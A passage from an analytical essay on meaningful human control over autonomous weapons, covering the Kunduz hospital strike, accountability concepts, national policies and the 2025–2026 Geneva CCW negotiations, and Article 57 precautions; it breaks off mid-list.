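The United States offered condolence payments to more than 170 people and families. According to Doctors Without Borders, the victims could not sue the US military in either the United States or Afghanistan. An independent commission that investigates breaches of the laws of war could not take up the case because it needed the consent of both governments.

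The Kunduz attack, like the record of American drone strikes, suggests that having people in the process is not enough to keep an attack lawful. It is weaker evidence about the full targeting cycle, because nobody had developed or vetted the compound as a target the way staff did before the Belgrade bombing. It also shows that a military can establish in detail who did what and still leave the victims without a trial or an independent inquiry.

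### Does a record make responsibility easier to trace?

Supporters of the distributed view can argue that a documented process makes responsibility clearer. Ekelhof notes that staff should already be able to trace each target to the campaign's objectives. If the record also names the person who gave each approval, investigators can ask each of them what they knew and why they agreed. A soldier who fires in close combat may leave no such record.

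The Kunduz investigators had this kind of evidence. The ground commander said he had believed the convoy was under fire at an intersection 600 metres from the target. Video, radio recordings and tracking data showed that the convoy was kilometres away, and the investigators called his account "implausible". Without those records, they might have had to choose between his word and the crew's.

Tracing responsibility still depends on who controls the investigation. General John Campbell, the top American commander in Afghanistan, appointed the investigators and decided which findings to accept. He approved their detailed answers, which criticised several headquarters, but rejected most of the general findings as unrelated to the strike's "proximate cause". An inquiry focused mainly on the proximate cause will tend not to extend far beyond the people who fired.

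Campbell did order wider changes, including a rule that aircraft carry the no-strike list before take-off. He also substituted a recommendation that each headquarters accept the risk that comes with its power to approve an attack, instead of "retaining the authority and delegating the risk". This is a real danger of distributed control, because a headquarters can keep the right to decide while leaving the people below it to take the blame.

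### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame in automated systems often falls on the nearest human operator, even when the operator had little control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that their mistakes drew attention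 away from the people who had made those mistakes likely.

Kunduz fits this pattern only in part. The gunship's crew had over an hour, they could see that the convoy was safe, and some of them doubted their instructions, so they had far more control than the operators Elish describes. The military also disciplined a general. Because it withheld the names of those it disciplined, outsiders can't tell how it divided the penalties between the crew and the headquarters that had failed to pass on the hospital's location.

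The concept works better as a warning about the loitering munitions. If an operator has five seconds to judge a picture and lets a munition strike the school yard, the record will show that a trained person saw the picture and didn't abort. It may contain much less about the officer who decided that one operator could supervise six munitions. A complete record can make an unfair accusation look well founded, so a record of approvals should also show how much time, information and authority each person had.

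### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish whether somebody can answer for a system from whether the system does what people have reason to want. They adapt a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if they guided it through their own capacity to respond to reasons, and they derive from it two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

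*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A signature alone isn't enough, because that person must be able to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for using it.

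In the planned launch of the six munitions to protect the relief flights, the commander's reasons are to keep the air corridor safe and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The munitions respond to the radar's type, the boundary on the map and the clock, but not to the children in the school yard or the landing of the last relief aircraft, both of which bear on whether the strike is justified. The munitions therefore fail the tracking condition in the school yard case. They might meet it over open sea, where a radar of the right type is almost certainly on a warship and such facts are unlikely to arise.

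The crew could help the whole system meet the condition. If a munition sends a clear picture early enough for an operator to recognise the school and abort, the munition and the operator together respond to the children's presence.

Tracing gives a different result. If the commander knew that the munitions ignore everything except the radar signal, and approved the launch knowing that the square contained villages, investigators can trace the strike to an informed decision. If engineers told the commander only that the munitions "attack military radars", the commander's signature is much weaker evidence of an informed decision. Someone else in the chain might still meet the tracing condition, such as an engineer who understood the limitation and chose not to mention it.

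The documents that the targeting cycle produces mostly help with tracing an attack to the people responsible, and do little to make a munition respond to the presence of a school. If the idea is extended beyond machines, Kunduz shows the same gap in a process run by people. Investigators could trace the attack to particular commanders, but the commanders' decisions didn't respond to an entry on the no-strike list.

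The requirement of "at least one human" is also easy to meet. A military could appoint one well-trained officer to sign for every launch, deliberately creating a moral crumple zone. Requiring this person to understand the weapon offers some protection, but an officer who understands it perfectly may still have no power to change its design or refuse the mission.

### Oversight before, during and after

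Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework spreads the task more widely. It treats accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, which requires somebody to do the questioning. The framework is a grid with three layers (institutions, people working with technology, and the technology itself) and three periods (before, during and after a weapon's deployment). For the six munitions, one could fill it in like this:

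| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The government sets the mandate | Someone outside the operation can question it | An independent body examines the results |
| People and procedures | The commander approves the launch under the rules of engagement | The crew watches and can recall the munitions | The unit reports what happened and why |
| Technology | Engineers test the target profile and set the limits | The data link carries pictures and abort orders | Logs and images show what each munition detected |

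Independent oversight is hardest to provide while an autonomous weapon is in use. Dutch forces have a political mandate before a mission and a review after it, but Verdiesen identified a gap in independent oversight during the weapon's use. Few militaries would let an outsider interrupt an attack, and there may be no time to interrupt a munition that dives within seconds.

At Kunduz, MSF staff knew the building was a hospital and phoned contacts in Kabul and Washington while the gunship was firing, but they had no direct line to anyone who could order the crew to stop. Afterwards, the American command gave MSF direct contact details for its operations centre.

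## Where governments and the Geneva talks place human control

Whether a military must provide any of these safeguards depends on its own government's policy and on any rules that eventually come out of the international talks in Geneva. Most official texts place human control across a weapon's whole life, but they are less definite about what people must still be able to do once the weapon is searching for a target.

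### Four national policies

American officials prefer the term "judgement" to "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attack, as long as they target objects and not people. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or request operator input.

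In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained why it refers to human "judgement" rather than "control". It argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgement over the use of force. Article 36 uses a similar example to argue for more substantive control, while the United States concludes that control is the wrong thing to measure. Operating a weapon and judging an attack are different, but the US standard of "appropriate" judgement sets no minimum, so outsiders can't use it to show that a particular launch involved too little judgement.

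Britain's 2018 paper for the talks, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, is closer to Ekelhof's account. The paper lists stages at which people can influence what a weapon will do, which it calls touchpoints, in design, testing and training as well as in the targeting cycle. Since 2022 British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand.

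Australia presented the distributed view almost as a doctrine. Its 2019 paper described a "system of control" in which legal reviews, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each provide part of the control. Australian forces already applied much of this system to ordinary weapons, which makes the approach practical but also means that few new weapons would fall outside it.

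The Dutch government, which once adopted its advisers' "wider loop", has since moved towards specific legal limits. In 2022 the Netherlands and six other European states proposed a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, with rules for all other autonomous weapons. Under those rules, people would have to approve any substantial change to a weapon's mission and be able to switch it off, unless that was technically impossible.

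| Government | Stages that count | What is mandatory | Human act close to the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design, testing, senior review, training and use | Senior approval for most new systems, realistic testing, and a weapon that stops or asks when it can't stay within the intended time and area | Only if the weapon has to ask |
| United Kingdom | The whole life of the weapon | Human involvement that suits the context | None, if preset limits are enough |
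| Australia | The whole life of the weapon | Existing law, including legal review of new weapons | None in particular |
| Netherlands | The whole life of the weapon | Under the 2022 proposal, human approval of major changes to the mission | None routinely, but people must be able to switch the weapon off where feasible |

The six loitering munitions could pass all four tests if engineers had tested them properly and the crew could recall them. The American directive comes closest to requiring a late human decision, because a munition that strayed outside its square would have to stop or request human input. That rule would not apply at the school yard, which is inside the square.

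### The December 2025 draft

The talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Between 2024 and 2026 the group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegates revised from session to session.

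The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, has provisions on human control in Box III, which deals with use, and Box IV, which deals with the weapon's life cycle. Both contain the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but they would place different requirements on a state.

| Provision | Key words | What a state would have to do |
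|---|---|---|
| Box III, paragraph 2 | "It is prohibited" | Refrain from using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires |
| Box III, paragraph 6 | "is needed" | Make sure, through human judgement and control, that the weapon's use and effects are lawful |
| Box III, paragraph 7 | "should ensure" | Take practical measures, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
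| Box IV, paragraph 3 | "should" ensure | Provide human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle |

Box III concerns a particular use of the weapon, so the officer who launches the six munitions would need grounds to expect their effects in that square during those two hours to be lawful. Box IV concerns the institution that builds, buys and fields the weapon. A defence ministry could satisfy it with records of design decisions, tests and training courses.

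A state could satisfy either box and fail the other. An army might satisfy Box IV by testing a munition for years, then fail Box III by launching it over a crowded district with a six-hour search time. Another might satisfy Box III by confining a munition to a stretch of empty sea for ten minutes, but fail Box IV because it had barely tested the weapon. The draft sensibly called for both, because good testing doesn't make up for a reckless launch.

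Neither box would require anyone to watch the attack. Under paragraph 7, a human must assess the legal obligations, and the system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" would allow a timer to replace a data link, in which case the munition would stop searching after two hours but nobody could recall it before then.

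The draft also set duties to preserve human judgement and control without prohibiting weapons that inherently lack them, as Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). A prohibition would bar a government from fielding such a weapon, while a provision saying only that it "should" preserve control would let it field the weapon and argue about whether its precautions were adequate.

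By July 2026 the chair had turned the boxes into numbered paragraphs of a draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but asked to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a limit to targets that are military by nature. Such targets, which include tanks and warships, can't return to civilian use before a munition finds them. The restored limit wouldn't help when the enemy parks a military radar in a school yard, because the radar is still military by nature there.

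### How "human" moved from one word to the other

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a United Nations transcript of the session, records a long debate over the change. The UN made the transcript with speech-recognition software and does not treat it as an official record.

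Israel supported the reversal because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Its delegate said people might exercise judgement through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need, and that focusing only on one point in the life cycle would miss the others.

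Pakistan answered that people draw the boundary, set the duration and choose the target profile, so the text could only mean their control. Leaving out "human" would invite the idea that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Norway called the reversal a major concession but was willing to consider it if the rest of the package preserved the meaning of human control.

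Under the chair's proposal, human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate saw that this condition could defeat the requirement for control, because a commander could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a launch would be lawful, whether or not anyone could restrain the weapon afterwards.

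Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Norway wanted this to include reassessment when circumstances change, since the duty to take constant care to spare civilians doesn't end at launch. Israel objected that the chair's wording might require a human determination for each specific use. It wanted the paragraph to require a lawful result and leave open how people reached it.

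Suppose the crew of the six munitions learns at 11:35 that the enemy is towing a radar into the school yard. The three proposals would then work out roughly as follows:

| Proposal | Before launch | At 11:35 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | The use must comply with the law | The paragraph adds nothing to existing legal duties |
| Chair | Someone must determine that the expected effects are lawful | The earlier determination may already satisfy the paragraph, though existing law may still require the crew to stop |
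| Ireland, with Norway's addition | Someone must make that judgement | The crew must be able to act on a new judgement, for example by recalling the munition |

Singapore thought the Irish wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Norway replied that its version did not require constant control, only that when the law demands a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

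Norway's reply is persuasive for the munitions, which search for two hours, but it doesn't fully answer Singapore, because a defensive gun may fire before anyone can form a new judgement. The rule would work better if it also let commanders use a weapon nobody can stop only when a new judgement is unlikely to be needed. That would permit the gun on an isolated ship and make it harder to justify using a munition without a data link over inhabited land.

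The ICRC took a middle position. It accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but asked for human control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It shared the concern that compliance should include acting on a legal determination as well as making one.

The delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were obligations. The ICRC said all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, even if the details varied. Israel called them tools for particular circumstances and said the United States and South Korea shared this understanding. Canada didn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations either. The reference to the number of engagements had been removed. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back, and Norway explained that a cap forces users to authorise the weapon again before it continues.

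On 3 September the chair circulated a revision. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, the chair had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could finish. They left in the early hours of the next morning. The report kept "control and human judgement" in the reversed order. The chair presented it the following week at the preparatory meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where speech-recognition software mistranscribed the phrase as "controlling human judgment".

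According to the chair, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of the weapon's life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The report therefore still places control in both the weapon's use and its life cycle, as the December draft did.

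The life-cycle part is much thinner, though. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but doesn't identify who asked for which cut.

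These losses are a problem for the view that human control is distributed across the targeting cycle. If people exercise control partly by designing and testing a weapon, an international text should set standards for design and testing. A government can't easily cite its engineers' work as evidence of control while resisting any common requirement that the weapon be predictable. It could reply that national reviews cover this, but other governments would then have to trust reviews they seldom see.

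The adopted description of an autonomous weapon may compensate a little. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the official report, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without intervention by a human operator.

Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new words meant the same, but Sari doubts it. A launcher is built to work with its missile, whereas in a network one sensor may find the target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack, and this combination can change from day to day. The looser wording makes it easier to treat the airfield's four connected systems, including the labelling software, as one weapon. Sari points out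 that wording this broad might also require states to conduct a legal review of any sensor merely capable of feeding such a network.

### A group that people chose, or a category

A machine-generated United Nations transcript records several understandings about paragraph 25 that the chair read out shortly before the adoption. The description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. On that reading, it includes a loitering munition with an automatic mode even if the crew always flies it manually. This reading depends on the words "is capable of", which Sari's quotation from the official report confirms.

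The chair then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon still fits the description if people set a category or class of targets and the system works out for itself which objects in it to identify, select and engage. No delegation challenged this explanation when the chair invited comments.

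The six munitions search for a category of target, so they are still autonomous weapons no matter how carefully the staff drew the square. A government can't avoid that description by pointing out that a human approved the category.

Some attacks will be hard to classify. A drone crew might watch twelve armoured vehicles leave a depot, and an officer might order munitions to destroy them. People have then determined the group. But if the drone loses sight of the column for twenty minutes, the munitions can look only for armoured vehicles in roughly the right place. They may find a different unit, or a bus that has joined the convoy. The order still refers to the original twelve vehicles, but the weapon is in practice searching for a category. Whether people determined the targets would then depend on whether the weapon could still tell those vehicles from similar ones.

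### Turkey's and Russia's readings

At the same session, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person authorised earlier. Turkey added that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

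Turkey was less isolated on constant control than its statement might suggest, since Norway and Pakistan had both supported wording that expressly ruled out requiring it. But they also wanted a lasting ability to act on a new judgement, which Turkey's reading leaves out. A government could accept Turkey's full statement about constant control and still insist on a working abort signal.

Russia went further at the preparatory meeting the following week. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. If each state alone decides what counts as human control, other governments have little basis for saying that a weapon lacks it, even if they all use the same phrase.

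### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In September, 76 states, including 70 parties to the convention, supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. The legal news site Jurist reported that campaigners counted 98 states in November, though that figure also includes states that were only open to the idea.

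The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

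The parties agreed that the Group of Governmental Experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

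A mandate to elaborate at least lets the group keep working on the text about control. Delegates could restore the cap on engagements or the Irish wording about capacity. But the new drafting also requires consensus, so a single government that prefers to define control for itself can again block either change.

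## The objection that control must be exercised over each attack

Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgement while a weapon operates. Their proposals rest on a broader objection to the distributed view, which is that control over the process can't make up for a lack of control over the attack itself. Critics argue that early judgements go out of date, that approving a class of objects is not the same as choosing a target, and that the distributed view rules out almost nothing.

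### Early judgements go out of date

In a 2025 statement to governments, Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Its main example is proportionality. After an officer weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain, more civilians may arrive or the gain may shrink. More careful staff work can't solve this, because staff can't know in advance what will change before the attack.

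Human Rights Watch doesn't demand absolute control. It accepts that a "kill switch" or preset limits may provide some control, but the switch's value depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and limits become less reliable the further ahead someone sets them.

The military gain from a strike may also depend on the larger operation it belongs to. The ICRC accepts that a force using loitering munitions against radars may count what each strike contributes to a concerted attack on the enemy's air defences. But that attack must be a finite event with defined limits. For example, if the strikes are meant to protect relief flights over a besieged city, hitting another radar no longer contributes to that goal once the flights end.

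Defenders of early judgement can reply that the law concerns expectations. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, so a commander who reasonably expected little harm has not broken this rule if a family arrives after the bomb is released. With almost every weapon, some time passes between the last decision and the impact. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that control can be meaningful even if no one supervises the weapon as it operates. A crew has this kind of control over a guided bomb if it understands the weapon and has good reason to expect that conditions at the target will stay the same for another 40 seconds.

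This reply shows that some delay is compatible with control, but not that every delay is. Suppose that in each hour there is a 5 per cent chance of a change at the target that would alter the commander's judgement. The chance that the judgement no longer holds after *t* hours is then 1 − 0.95^*t*.

| Time since the last check | Chance that the judgement no longer holds |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.06% |
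| 10 minutes | 0.9% |
| 2 hours | 10% |
| 6 hours | 26% |
| 3 days | 98% |

The real rate depends on the place, and may be close to zero for a radar on an uninhabited island and very high for a bridge during an evacuation. The time that matters runs from the last check of the facts, not from launch. If the latest image of a building is six hours old, a bomb that falls for 40 seconds relies on an older judgement than a munition that searches for ten minutes over ground a drone has just filmed. At Minab, the information was already years out of date at launch.

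Human Rights Watch is therefore right that it matters how long ago a judgement was made. But investigators have to look at the earlier stages of targeting to find out when it was made, as proponents of the distributed view recommend.

### Approving a class is not choosing a target

Ekelhof argues that people largely select targets before launch. This is true when a commander approves a particular building, but a commander who approves "rocket launchers" as a type of target has not selected any particular launcher.

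This distinction underlies Sari's view that the duty of verification concerns the actual object under attack. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the long shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

War crimes judgments take a similar approach. In the case against the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević, the judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks within it were lawful. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, the duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list.

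The objection is strongest for weapons that target people. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A wounded soldier can become protected within seconds. A planner who approves "enemy soldiers" as a class can't judge these cases in advance.

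For some objects, though, a judgement about the class can also settle the status of each member. If staff establish that everything in an area that could trigger the weapon is a military objective, they know that whatever it strikes will be one, even if they don't know which one. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine by its sound, shape and direction of travel. A merchant ship is unlikely to match. But a weapon designed to detect utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting.

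This reply works for distinctive military equipment in places where nothing civilian can match the profile. It establishes only that the target is military, so it doesn't help with the radar in the school yard, a lawful type of target surrounded by children. Someone also has to judge the danger to the people nearby. Headquarters had done this for the compound the F-16 pilot bombed through cloud, but nobody had for the school yard.

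### Does the "wider loop" exclude anything?

Before soldiers launch any weapon, somebody has set an aim, approved the weapon and given an order. If these acts of planning are enough for control, a military can describe almost any launch as controlled.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, call the Dutch "wider loop" overly permissive for this reason. They accept that it may have some relevance to deliberate attacks on targets that people have located beforehand, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targets, especially where civilians are present. Their shorter article, *Filling the Empty Box*, describes a "wedge" between a state's duty of care towards civilians and its practical ability to fulfil it. Loitering munitions already create this problem, since conditions may change after the last human decision that could influence the strike.

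A related worry is that militaries will abandon the limits that made a weapon acceptable. Human Rights Watch compares autonomous weapons with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Supporters often said cluster munitions would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This history is a good reason to distrust a limit that a commander can remove without anyone else's consent, though it doesn't prove that states will do the same with autonomous weapons.

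Defenders of the wider loop can answer that their standard excludes some launches. The Dutch advisers required informed decisions, tested weapons and trained users, so launching an untested munition over a town would fail their standard even if an officer signed the order.

Britain's Brimstone missile shows that decisions made earlier in the targeting cycle can restrict how a weapon is used in practice. In one mode, the missile searches a box that its operator has drawn and attacks targets it finds there. An early version worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007, the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that would let a person select the target with a laser. The case supports the distributed view, because rules set at an earlier stage stopped crews from using the missile autonomously. It supports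 the critics at least as much, because the solution was to restore a human choice of target.

The charge that the wider loop excuses any weapon is too strong against the Dutch advice, which set real conditions. But it is fair against anyone who treats a list of the people involved in a launch as proof of control, because the list doesn't establish that any of them made the judgement the attack required.

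### Schwarz on people inside the system

Critics who want a person to judge each attack usually assume that the person will be capable of real judgement. Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, doubts this, and argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that AI-enabled weapons gradually erode the capacity for moral judgement in the people who are supposed to control them.

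An operator in an AI-enabled system knows the battlefield largely through sensors, software and a screen, which influence what the operator notices and which actions seem possible. The common assumption that technology is a neutral tool and its user stays in charge therefore seems less reasonable for such a system than for a rifle. Schwarz uses the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for a network in which people and machines continually affect one another's decisions. When such a network is designed for speed and efficiency, Schwarz argues, people start to reason in the terms the system provides and have less room for moral reflection.

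One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicle crews find and attack targets three times as fast as they could by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest", and a person chooses from it. An army engineer compared the software to an extra soldier in the tank. If Schwarz is right, a person can make the final choice and still have lost much of the ability to question it.

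This is a problem for both camps, because a rule requiring someone to approve each strike would achieve little if operators were no longer able to judge, and adding more people would not help if they all worked through the same kind of system.

The argument also gives the distributed view some support. A planner who has a week, access to independent evidence and nobody demanding an answer may be better able to reflect morally than an operator with ten seconds. This advantage disappears if the planner relies on software that sets the same pace and offers the same options as the operator's.

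ATLAS is limited evidence for the loss of judgement, since the army's goal of speed doesn't show what happened to its crews' reasoning. The effect probably varies with training and design. West Point cadets, for example, followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public. A force that took Schwarz's warning seriously could slow down decisions about fixed targets, where a few more minutes usually do little harm.

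### What Article 57 requires before and after launch

Both sides appeal to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places several duties to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Supporters of early control can point out that this phrase includes planners and doesn't require a person at the weapon.

But the phrase can also include the people at the end of the process. When governments negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only higher commands could realistically carry out these duties. Sari explains that most states now reject this restriction. Britain's military manual applies the duties to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

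How much planners can complete before launch depends on the duty and on whether they know the target.

| Duty | What planners can do before launch | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Gather and test intelligence, and decide which objects are military | Confirm that this particular object is one of them |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Choose the weapon, time and area | Adjust to the surroundings of a target the weapon has just found |
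| Don't launch an attack expected to cause excessive harm | Judge a known target | Judge a target that nobody knew about |
| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Compare known targets | Compare the objects the weapon finds |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it | Issue the warning if they know where the attack will take place | Warn people in a place that nobody expected |
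| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Provide a sensor, a data link and someone with authority | Recognise the problem and stop the attack |

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the right one. For the refinery's loading terminal, staff can do nearly all of this in advance, and the crew then confirms the location. With a loitering munition, the user makes the legal decision about a class of objects, while the munition gathers some of the information and identifies the individual target.

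The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on information that arrives after planning, so planners can't fulfill it in advance. It applies when "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the attack may cause excessive harm. In a 1973 commentary on the draft, the ICRC separately addressed the duties of the people who launch an attack, because earlier observations might be wrong and circumstances might have changed.

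Read literally, "becomes apparent" could reward ignorance. If a munition sends back no pictures and nobody else is watching the area, its users may never learn that children are standing beside the radar. They could then argue that the duty to stop never arose because they had chosen a weapon that sent back no information.

The ICRC rejects this argument, saying that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the crew could have used a munition with a camera and an abort signal, the law may have required them to choose it. A built-in timer or self-deactivation feature does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and neither do commanders' instructions before the attack.

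Commanders still have some freedom, because they only have to do what is feasible. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, there may be no time to use a weapon that requires human confirmation. The argument that confirmation is not feasible is much weaker when a force has hours to prepare and chooses a weapon without a data link because it is cheaper.

Article 57 allows planners to complete much of the work early, particularly for a named target. It doesn't require someone to watch every weapon until impact. But when new information could change the judgement, commanders must do what is feasible so that someone can receive and act on it.

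### Three attempts to combine the views

Amoroso and Tamburrini want different levels of control for different uses. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses one.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, but a person can stop it.
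5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2. Level 3 may be enough for an autonomous weapon that attacks targets people have already chosen, because someone then only has to confirm that conditions haven't changed. Level 4 may be acceptable for purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Loitering, swarming and decisions based on machine learning make a weapon less predictable, so they shift the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2.

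Level 5 generally fails, even if people have set limits beforehand, unless the space and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace the targeting decision to a human. If a crew fires a salvo at "that specific line of enemy tanks", and the missiles only coordinate which missile hits which tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the attack as level 1. They would not make an exception for a Brimstone searching a box, although they call it a borderline case.

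In a later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the strict default partly by how hard it is to predict what autonomous weapons will do. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but a government could not grant itself one. This addresses the fear that the wider loop will be used to excuse anything, but the exceptions need international agreement, which has been very hard to reach in the Geneva talks.

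The scale also doesn't record the age of the information. If a person selected a building months ago, that looks like level 1 even if nobody has checked the building since. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with information separately, by requiring weapons to give operators understandable data and reasons for the machine's suggestions.

Kwik's operationalisation starts from the commander, who must understand and restrict the weapon, predict its effects and be accountable for the result. This approach fits how staff already plan attacks, and most of the commander's tasks take place before launch. It places less weight on a person's last chance to intervene, so it works best when the commander's prediction is likely to hold until the strike.

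Sari accepts the critics' point about specificity. Nobody knows the individual target when the weapon is activated, so people can't finish verifying it then. If only people may verify targets, no autonomous weapon can be lawful, a view that neither the ICRC nor most states hold. Sari therefore concludes, as many of the critics would not, that a machine may do part of the verification, provided it meets the standard the law sets for people.

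Two systems show how much this can involve. Sari's first model is based on the Harpy, which recognises hostile radars by their emissions and so applies the user's legal category fairly directly. The second is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like. Sari imagines a version that searches for several kinds of vehicle, ranks those it finds and tracks one until it strikes. This version relies on visual features that may not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, so more can go wrong.

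Once the machine has found a target, someone or something still has to consider the danger to civilians. Sari offers three options:

- **Send the information to a person**, who makes the judgement. This slows the attack.
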